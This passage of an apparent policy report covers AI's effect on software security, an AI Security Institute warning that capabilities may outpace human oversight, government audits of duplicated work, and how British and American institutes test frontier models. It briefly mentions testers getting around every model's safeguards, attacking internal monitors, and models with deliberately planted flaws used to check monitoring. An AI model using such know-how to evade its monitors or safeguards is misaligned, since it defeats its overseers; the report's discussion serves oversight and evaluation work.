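
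Until recently, formal verification was too laborious for most software. Verifying the small operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

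This may be the fastest improvement in defence anywhere, measured by growth rate. The ratio of 123 to one is a misleading measure of the gain, because the seL4 proofs show that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while many of the new ones cover narrower properties. One of them shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. An attacker could still exploit a larger input, a different kind of mistake, or a fault in the hardware.

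The project has barely begun, measured by the number of systems still unprotected. Public registries list millions of open-source packages, though a few thousand probably matter far more than the rest because so much other software depends on them. Developers keep changing their code, and each change can invalidate a proof, so the work of renewing proofs will matter as much as the work of writing them.

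### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has sped up finding software flaws more than fixing them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that maintainers had so far patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many maintainers had not yet heard about the flaws in their software. Anthropic had found most of them only weeks earlier, and people had to check each one before reporting it.

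The Firefox browser shows that a well-staffed project can repair large numbers of flaws found with AI. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks, and Mozilla, its developer, repaired most of them in the next release. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* then announced that a single release in April included repairs for 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Other projects are therefore probably limited more by staff and money than by any technical difficulty in writing patches.

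Many important open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and AI can add to their workload. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, he explained that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 had described a real flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Much of the rest was plausible text from AI tools. Each false report takes time that his team could have spent on a real one. Stenberg was objecting to unchecked reports rather than to AI itself, since he has also praised researchers who used it carefully and sent him long lists of genuine bugs.

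Automated repair could relieve maintainers only if they trusted the patches enough to accept them quickly. Even at the 80% repair rate achieved in DARPA's contest, a maintainer who receives a patch doesn't know whether it is one of the good ones. Attaching a proof or thorough tests to each patch would help more than producing more patches. Companies and governments could also cooperate easily on this by paying people to review repairs to public code, since neither would have to give up any secrets.

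### Do the same models help attackers and defenders equally?

One argument for optimism is that tools for finding flaws help defenders as well as attackers, so if both have the same model, a better one leaves the balance between them unchanged. Mozilla is more optimistic, arguing that software contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders with good enough tools can eventually remove nearly all of them.

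The Firefox figures only partly support this. A stronger model found 12 times as many new flaws as Opus 4.6 had, though Mozilla probably also searched harder the second time. If few flaws had been left after the first search, the stronger model should have found few new ones. The supply may be finite but still last through several more generations of models.

Whether the same tools help attackers and defenders equally depends on what each side has to do. Attackers need to find only one opening. Suppose an organisation has 300 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of being unpatched. The chance that at least one is open to attack is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If better tools halve each system's chance of being unpatched, that figure falls only to 78%, so by this calculation defenders need to be almost perfect.

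But finding an opening is only the first step of most serious attacks. The simulated attack that AISI used on Kimi K3 has 32 steps, and a real defender might notice any of them. If the chance of detection is 5% at each step, an attacker completes all 32 unnoticed 19% of the time. If better monitoring doubles the chance of detection to 10%, that falls to 3%. Real systems and steps are not independent, so neither calculation is a forecast, but they suggest AI would help defenders more by monitoring networks than by searching for the last unpatched machine.

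Trusted access can give defenders a head start. In the table above, a one-month head start would cancel the month that defenders spend looking for the flaw. The benefit goes mainly to organisations given early access, and US rules on trusted partners now affect which ones American companies choose. A large software company may have weeks to search its own code, while a small hospital gets the model on the same day as the people who want to attack it. The hospital still benefits if its suppliers had early access and it installs their patches promptly.

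Patching mostly favours attackers, because publishing a patch reveals that a flaw exists before owners have had time to install the fix. Google's security company Mandiant, in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), found that among flaws exploited after a patch was available, the average time from the patch to the first known attack fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023, before capable AI agents existed. Verizon found that the median repair took much longer, 32 days, although the two companies looked at different sets of flaws. Some owners cannot patch quickly; a hospital, for example, may need a manufacturer's approval before it updates a scanner. Replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years, which became a concern again after the cryptography findings of 2026.

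Finding and repairing a flaw with AI may be cheap, as the $152 tasks show, but checking the patch, testing it and shutting down a system to install it are not, and maintainers and owners bear these costs. Attackers do none of this work and keep whatever they steal. A maintainer who secures a free library gets almost nothing from the thousands of companies that rely on it, which is another example of the free-riding problem.

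Equal access therefore probably helps attackers more where software is old, widely installed and slow to update. It may help defenders more where a company writes new code, because the company can search for flaws before attackers can examine the code. The dangerous period is the transition from old software to new code, which may be long.

Attackers appear to be benefiting from AI already. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. November's number was more than six times the monthly average for that period. Burnham gave no totals, and organisations may have become readier to suspect AI or to report an attack. Those changes are unlikely to explain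 all of such a large increase in one month, but a single month's increase is weak evidence of a long-term trend.

### Safety methods and the AISI letter

The measures so far concern security. For safety, the most authoritative recent judgement is the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote on 29 November. Burnham read two passages to MPs the next day. In one, the institute described evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was accelerating development. It said that how far this would go was highly uncertain, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. In the other, it said it believed, though this was again "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

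The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a third passage, in which AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The article also attributes to the letter the statement that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this himself between the two quotations, so the institute's position was more cautious than some of the coverage implied.

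The letter is expert opinion, not a measurement, but few experts are better placed to judge. AISI has tested models from all the leading companies, often before release, and does not sell any, though it has some interest in being thought necessary. It claims only that nobody has shown the methods will work on much stronger models, not that they will fail.

People inside the companies have expressed similar worries. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Kaplan describes Pachocki's later proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measures. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Lorica points to two problems that Anthropic raised.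 A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and companies could find better training methods while they waited.

The proposal also needs a measure of monitoring as good as the measure of capability, and none exists. In DARPA's contest, the judges knew where the flaws were, so they could mark each answer right or wrong. When a monitor reports that an AI agent has behaved well, there may be no known correct answer to check the report against, and so no way to tell whether the agent did behave well or the monitor missed something.

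Model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws, are safety research's closest equivalent to the score that DARPA gave security research. Independent testers could run a contest like Anthropic's search for a hidden aim on every new generation of models, with new flaws each time, to see whether the success rate rises or falls as models improve. The result would still depend on whether planted flaws resemble those that arise by accident, but safety research would have a score that could show decline as well as progress.

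## Government audits and official reviews

Government auditors can uncover some duplicated work that never reaches publication, because they can demand an agency's contracts, budgets and work records.

### How auditors define duplication

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It defines three terms in a guide for analysts, *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015). The examples in the table are invented.

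| Term | GAO's definition | Example from AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | More than one agency works on the same broad national need, and there is room to improve the service | CAISSI, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies all develop tests for AI models without agreeing who covers which risks |
| Overlap | Agencies or programmes have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries | CAISSI and an Energy Department laboratory use different tests to find out whether models help people make biological weapons |
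| Duplication | Agencies or programmes do the same things, or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries | Both run the same test on the same model and send the results to the same officials |

The first example is close to reality, since CAISI's mandate from the Commerce Department includes developing test methods with these agencies. An auditor would also need evidence that the agencies could organise the work better before calling this fragmentation.

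GAO's definition of duplication does not depend on what each agency knew or whether the second result added anything, so a deliberate replication would count. GAO addresses this later, when analysts list the good and bad effects of any duplication and look for evaluations that confirm them. GAO accepts that having several agencies in one field is sometimes beneficial.

The results also depend on what counts as a programme. In 2012 GAO found 209 federal programmes for science and technology education at 13 agencies. A year later a White House committee found 252 at 11 agencies, using a different definition and the next year's budget. A count of AI safety projects would also depend on the definition used, as counts of safety papers do.

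### The National Vulnerability Database

The best official measurement of duplicated work comes from defensive security. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISSI, runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software and hardware flaws. Analysts add details to each entry, including the flaw's severity, the kind of mistake that caused it and the products it affects. In February 2024 NIST's contract for this work lapsed, and processing almost stopped. That May the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps organisations respond to attacks, began adding much the same details to the same flaws. CISA expanded its analysis because NIST's backlog was growing, according to the think tank ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026).

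The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that both agencies completed the same task on the same flaw at least 21,000 times between May 2024 and December 2025, which cost NIST about $200,000. The auditors interviewed staff, read contracts and analysed the database's records. They could calculate these figures because every flaw has a standard identifying number, both agencies work through a similar short list of tasks, and NIST's contracts set the price of an analyst's time.

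The sum is small, less than $10 a task. In 2023 CISA paid nearly $3.8 million towards the database, about half of the database's funding. At that year's rate of spending, the duplicated tasks used less than 2% of the budget, though the estimate excludes overheads and any spending by CISA.

How the agencies divided the rest of the work may have mattered more. Identifying the affected products takes analysts the longest, and CISA stopped doing it in December 2024, partly for that reason. This left NIST as the only federal source of that information, while both agencies continued to score severity. NIST's backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. Two organisations can therefore duplicate the easier work while the hardest task is understaffed.

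It is less clear that the second severity score was a waste. NIST argued that people who report flaws may give biased scores, so an independent check is valuable. The auditors replied that NIST had offered no evidence of bias. But when their own specialists each rated a sample of flaws, two specialists gave identical ratings for only eight of 69 (12%). This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because a rating has eight components. Two people with a 76% chance of agreeing on each component, independent of the others, would match on all eight about that often. Still, if competent people often differ, a second score can help users avoid relying too heavily on the first.

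The auditors' method could not detect that benefit, since they counted a task as duplicated even when the two agencies' scores differed. However, both agencies used the same contractor, which made their scores more likely to contain the same mistakes and probably reduced the benefit.

Part of the problem was that NIST's system could not show which agency had supplied a detail. NIST was unwilling to use CISA's work until it had fixed this in March 2025. NIST accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations, including one to start coordinating with CISA immediately.

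### A list of 94 duties

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies 94 current AI requirements with effects across the US government, and ten bodies that oversee or advise on federal AI work. Auditors reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents, and interviewed officials.

At least four of the ten bodies GAO described have a duty to coordinate federal research. One is a working group that covers AI research at 32 agencies, and its responsibilities include the safety and security of AI systems. Another, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, advises the White House on research priorities. Having several coordinators for the same research could itself be a form of fragmentation, but GAO did not judge how well the bodies worked together.

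An inventory of duties can show who is responsible for what and may reveal duties that are unassigned or shared, but it cannot show whether the responsible bodies meet, read each other's plans or change their own as a result. Agencies also do not always act on auditors' recommendations. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about meeting federal AI requirements, and by July 2025 the agencies had carried out four.

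Inventories also go out of date quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained more than 100 AI requirements, and President Trump rescinded it 15 months later. The 94 requirements that GAO found in 2025 apply to federal bodies. Many concern how agencies use and buy AI, and none requires an AI company to coordinate its research with anyone.

### Lessons from buying AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases of AI by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government. Auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. The White House budget office had told agencies to use a GSA website to share what they learned, but none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons to share.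 Officials said this was because their policies did not require it. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed.

This audit concerned procurement, and GAO did not choose the 13 purchases to be representative. Its findings apply only partly to research. Unlike purchasing officials, researchers have a reason to write up their successes, because publications help their careers. But they seldom publish failures, so the lessons of a safety test that turned out to measure the wrong thing could easily be lost in the same way. Some of the lessons that GAO wanted agencies to record would help researchers directly, including those on contract terms for data rights and testing. Similar terms can determine what a government tester may examine and whom it may tell.

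### Audits of research coordination

GAO has audited the coordination of research in other fields. In 2019 it advised the agencies that coordinate research on quantum computing and synthetic biology to agree on their roles and on the outcomes they wanted.

*Federal Research Centers* (2024), a later GAO audit, reports that the Department of Homeland Security has committed over $3 billion since 2004 to projects at research centres run by nonprofits. One of the department's offices checks proposed projects for unnecessary overlap. GAO found that the department's policies did not require five of its parts with their own research budgets to tell that office what they were funding, so the office could miss overlap with their projects. This shows a risk of overlap, which is weaker evidence than the 21,000 matched tasks at NIST and CISA. The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations,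 but GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) still listed the problem as unresolved.

GAO's annual report gathers its recent findings on waste across the government. Of its 38 new topics, 17 concern duplication, overlap or fragmentation. One of these is military cybersecurity, where 23 providers do largely the same work for different parts of the Defense Department. None is AI safety research. GAO also found that the government's official inventory of its programmes, required by law since 2011, omits all defence programmes, so anyone who wanted to count federal projects on AI security would first have to compile a list.

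The most extensive audit of AI research coordination is the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), which examined how the European Commission carried out the EU's 2018 and 2021 AI plans and funded AI research from 2014 to 2022. The auditors reviewed documents, surveyed the 27 national authorities responsible for AI policy (20 replied), sampled ten completed research projects and visited the organisations behind four of them.

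The auditors concluded that the Commission and the member states had not coordinated effectively. A group of national officials was the only body that coordinated the plans. From 2018 to 2022 it did not discuss the research agenda, apart from some infrastructure, although research was the largest part of public support for AI. A second group of experts worked on the EU's digital research strategy, but the two groups did not coordinate. The Commission also lacked a system for monitoring what its AI research achieved. The EU exceeded its investment target for 2018 to 2020, but the gap between European and American investment more than doubled in that period.

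The European auditors contrasted these arrangements with those in the United States, where a permanent committee with written terms of reference worked on agencies' AI research agendas. This committee is apparently the Select Committee on GAO's list. But GAO did not test how well it works, so the American system may look better partly because nobody has examined it as closely. The European audit is also limited as evidence about safety, because it covered AI research of all kinds and its findings on trustworthy AI mostly concerned regulation.

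The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed that research needed measurable targets but warned that new indicators should not add to researchers' burdens. The same objection would apply to any register of AI safety projects.

British reviews have mostly covered other topics. For *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), the National Audit Office surveyed public bodies about their own use of AI, and 37% of the 87 that replied were already using it. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined AISI in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), based on written evidence and hearings. The committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and it asked the government to name any that had refused. It did not compare the institute's research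 with that of the companies.

### Where auditors' powers end

No published audit appears to have examined duplication between public and corporate AI safety research. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General is well placed to examine the public side, because CAISSI is part of the department. But the eight newest reports in its *Audits and Evaluations*, from September to November 2026, cover topics such as the census, weather forecasting and semiconductor subsidies.

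Auditors find it harder to examine the corporate side of this coordination. Legislatures set up auditors to find out how governments spend public money, and auditors' rights of access mostly depend on public funding. GAO can examine a federal agency's records, and it can usually examine a contractor's records if they directly relate to the contract. The European auditors were able to visit four EU-funded projects. AI companies pay for most of their safety research themselves, so auditors have no general right to see it. CAISI's testing agreements help a little, because an auditor could ask the centre for its copies of test results, but they don't give auditors access to research that a company has kept to itself.

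GAO's method would not be an obstacle, since its guide says that analysts can adapt it to compare public and private programmes. What auditors lack is the records. From both the government and the companies, they would need:

- a list of projects with start and end dates, including abandoned and unpublished ones;
- the staff time and computing power that each project used;
- evidence of what each team knew about the other's work, such as meeting notes and shared drafts;
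- results detailed enough for an expert to judge what the second project added;
- the agreements that determine what the two sides may tell each other. NIST has announced several of CAISSI's agreements, including one with GSA.

Tests of finished models would be the easiest place to start. The vulnerability auditors could match tasks because every flaw had a number, and auditors could match model tests by the test's name and the exact model version. If CAISSI and a developer had both run the same biological test on the same version, an auditor could find the match and then assess whether the second run added anything. Interpretability research has no such labels, so auditors would depend much more on expert judgement.

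Companies would worry about their secrets, but auditors have experience handling secret material. GAO reviewed a classified list of more than 200 military AI activities to choose cases for its procurement audit, then published its findings without the list. Congress could also give the job to private auditors. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a proposed law under which CAISI would license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. These auditors would also need access to research records, because they could learn very little from a finished model about which experiments its developer repeated.

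## Case studies: government testing bodies in Britain and the United States

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, do similar jobs under nearly opposite constraints. AISI has money and staff but no authority over the American companies whose models it most wants to test. The US government can pressure those companies in many ways, but CAISI is small, and in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports.

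### How AISI gets its models

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), but they still consider AISI highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and hired technical staff who could earn more in the private sector.

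Under this arrangement, the company gets a free search for flaws by specialists, and AISI sees the model while there is still time to fix it. For its most useful tests, AISI also needs versions of the model with the safeguards switched off and access to the internal monitoring systems that one of its teams attacks. A company could withdraw any of this access without breaking the law.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind under a new memorandum of understanding, which is not normally legally binding. Google DeepMind announced the agreement in December 2025 and promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI and to publish joint work. The research topics include monitoring a model's written reasoning, and models that harm people's wellbeing while following instructions correctly.

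Such agreements make AISI unusually able to notice duplicated work. If two companies are separately building the same monitoring tool, AISI may be the only organisation that has seen both projects. It may not be free to tell them, since companies share their plans in confidence. But it could direct its own staff and grants towards questions neither company is studying.

AISI can do much of its published research without anyone's permission. For example, it downloads open models and tests them to measure how far they lag behind closed ones. For a study of political persuasion published in *Science*, researchers from AISI and several universities had almost 77,000 British adults talk to 19 language models about political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. AISI could probably have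 done most of this study without any company's help, so a dispute over access threatens its pre-release testing much more than its other research.

### Does needing permission make AISI less independent?

A tester that needs a company's permission has a reason not to upset it. If AISI publishes an embarrassing result, the company can withhold its next model. Staff who know this may soften their wording even if nobody asks them to. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew, and described it as treading a delicate path. That October AISI wrote that it wanted to work with frontier developers on good practice that might later inform formal standards, and that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for them. AISI is a research body with no power to mandate anything, so this position need not be a sign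 of timidity.

The main reply is that early access makes the findings useful, because a tester that first sees a model on release day can only warn people about flaws that attackers can already use. AISI also gets its money from the government, not from the companies, and it has published unwelcome findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI researchers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, also published their November letter to the prime minister.

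The finding about safeguards applied to the whole industry, so no single company had much reason to resent it. A damaging result about one named model, just before its launch, would be harder to publish. Outsiders can't tell how AISI has handled any such cases, because they don't see the results it decides not to publish. AISI could reduce suspicion that it withholds damaging results by agreeing with each company, before testing starts, on what it will publish and when. The company would then have to raise any objection before anyone knew the result.

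### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI also tests models under agreements with their developers. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI's new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the total to five large developers. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the new agreements marked a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the two older agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

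CAISSI has $10 million a year, according to ABC News, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

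By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which fits Reich's view that companies benefit from being able to cite government test results.

Some of CAISSI's work still reached the public through a partner. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The questions are ambiguous because the same procedure might make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly; the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use.

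The government chose the subject and supplied its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the capacity to build the test. This is a sensible division of work for a centre with little money, but it doesn't replace the missing reports. Scale sells testing services and hopes to repeat the arrangement in other fields. A company's benchmark also has less authority than a government's judgement on a particular model.

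CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) used car safety as an example of what government testing could achieve. A US agency crash-tests new cars and rates them on a five-star scale, and manufacturers advertise good ratings. Companies therefore have much more reason to make safer cars than they would if the agency kept the ratings private.

### Political interference or greater influence?

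Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, on matters as serious as biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in this area.

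Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Trump had shown new interest in the subject. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), and within days the force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. He also asked his science advisers for a report on risks. Such officials may act sooner on a testing centre's results if the centre advises them directly.

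The new reporting line probably did not cause CAISSI to stop publishing, because CAISSI had stopped by August and the former officials described the reporting line as recent in November. The loss of two directors might explain the halt, since acting heads tend to avoid controversial decisions. Both views could be right, because a centre can gain the president's attention and lose its freedom to publish at the same time. If CAISSI starts publishing again and some of its findings embarrass companies or the White House, the fear of interference will look exaggerated.

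### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second American testing process. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, has the most important role in it. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has five steps for a participating company.

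1. Testing. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. Designation. The same process sets a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model reaches it and becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term any further.
3. Government access. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
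4. Trusted access. The developer and the government choose trusted partners to receive the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools.
5. General release. The developer needs no licence. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

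The government gets the model 30 days before the trusted partners do, and the order doesn't specify how long the trusted partners then have it before the public. The government can use its 30 days to secure federal systems, but other defenders have to wait. If open models still catch up on cyber tasks within four to seven months, a 30-day delay uses up 14% to 25% of that time.

In the order, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the flaws people find, and decide which repairs are most urgent. This could reduce duplication, such as maintainers receiving the same report several times. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

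CAISI has no defined part in this. The agencies in charge need only consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Two parts of the US government might therefore test the same model for similar abilities, one in secret and the other without publishing its results. GAO would probably classify this as at least overlap.

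### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is badly chosen or a test is faulty, nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to notice. The federation also complains that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can check whether an organisation deserves to be one.

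It proposes two changes:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and experience of working with these agencies, and they take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.
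- NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. A more serious weakness is that these centres depend on the government for much of their income, and the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the centres would not be independent of the agency whose work they were checking, though they would be independent of the companies. Still, separate specialists could find mistakes that the NSA's staff had missed, especially if they were free to write their own tests rather than only rerun the NSA's.

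The second change, publishing the criteria, would be cheaper and easier. It would reveal nothing about a model's abilities, and it would let a small hospital supplier find out whether it could apply.

### The case for secrecy

The White House did not respond when asked why it was keeping its framework for these reviews private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies that officials did not brief in August may stay out of a scheme they know little about. Senate Democrats complained at the same time that the administration's approach to AI was unclear (Gioino, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

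There is no official explanation for the secrecy. The best case for it begins with the risk that models will be trained on the test questions and get misleadingly good scores. Scale's head of policy gave this as the reason for keeping DualChem's test data private. A published list of what a model can break into would also help attackers, and companies would share less if the government might reveal their trade secrets.

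These are good reasons to hide test questions and some of the results. Whether to hide the threshold is harder to decide, because companies need to know roughly where it is, but a company that knew it exactly might tune a model to score just below it. None of this is a reason for the government to hide the procedure itself, such as how a company applies or appeals.

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the scheme is really voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that it isn't. The Commerce Department applied its export controls to Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The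 think tank argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does on its own.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure, but we can't tell from OpenAI's case what would have happened to a company that refused. The think tank, a strong critic of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

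Such pressure could help or hinder research. A company that fears export controls is more likely to let government testers in, but it is also less likely to volunteer its own worrying results if officials might use them to delay a launch.

### The dispute over first access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

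Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and limited it to American organisations. Kelly noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. Two days later, Conner wrote that it was still an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

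The American position had some merit, since it is reasonable to repair federal computer systems before more people can use a model that may find flaws in them. But testing in sequence leaves less time for whoever goes second. If a company allows six weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and the Americans use their full 30 days first, AISI has 12 days left. Testing in parallel would give both the full six weeks. Going second would be an advantage if the Americans shared their results, since AISI could then concentrate on what they had not tested. But CAISI published no reports, so AISI would have had to get those results through private contacts.

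In May, Olson (2026) argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. The September dispute revealed the main difficulty with this idea, which is that the companies answer first to the US government, even though AISI may have the better-funded testers.

Britain has also strengthened its ties with other countries. On 13 October it renewed a 2024 agreement with Canada (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The two governments will work on compatible security standards and share information about new capabilities and testing methods. They can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests but have not committed to either.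 Canada can offer researchers and a second opinion, but it cannot give AISI access to American models.

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary, and Washington can interrupt it | Voluntary agreements with five large developers, whose government can also restrict their models |
| Publication | Frequent | Own reports halted by August 2026; some joint work released by partners |
| Independence | Needs companies' goodwill | Reportedly answers informally to the White House |
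| Funding | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year |

More money would help CAISI with only one of these four problems. Publishing again would cost little and make the centre's work useful to AISI and university researchers.

### Is a second government's test duplication?

When the international network of institutes began, CSIS hoped that the member institutes would save time and money by dividing up research instead of repeating it. CSIS also warned that developers could face prohibitive costs if they had to prove a model safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions.

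The published joint tests suggest that some repetition is worthwhile. In December 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor released results from their tests of OpenAI's o1 model, for which each institute used its own hacking challenges. On the 40 American challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%. On the British challenges at apprentice level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. o1 therefore ranked first only on the American challenges. Its lead there was just four challenges, so the reversal may be due to chance. Even then, the second test was useful because it showed that neither ranking was reliable.

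In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. One institute working alone could easily have mistaken an effect of its own method for a property of the model.

AISI and CAISI avoided duplicating work by assessing Kimi K3 jointly, but they published a single set of results, so neither could independently check the other's. That was probably reasonable for an open model, since anyone can download Kimi K3 and repeat the tests. Before a closed model is released, other governments may be the only ones able to repeat its tests.

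The benefit of adding another government falls quickly as more join. Suppose each institute has a 70% chance of noticing a particular dangerous ability, and there is a 50% chance that a common cause, such as shared test questions, makes them all succeed or fail together. Otherwise their results are independent.

| Institutes | Chance that at least one notices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 80.5% |
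| 3 | 83.7% |
| 10 | 85.0% |

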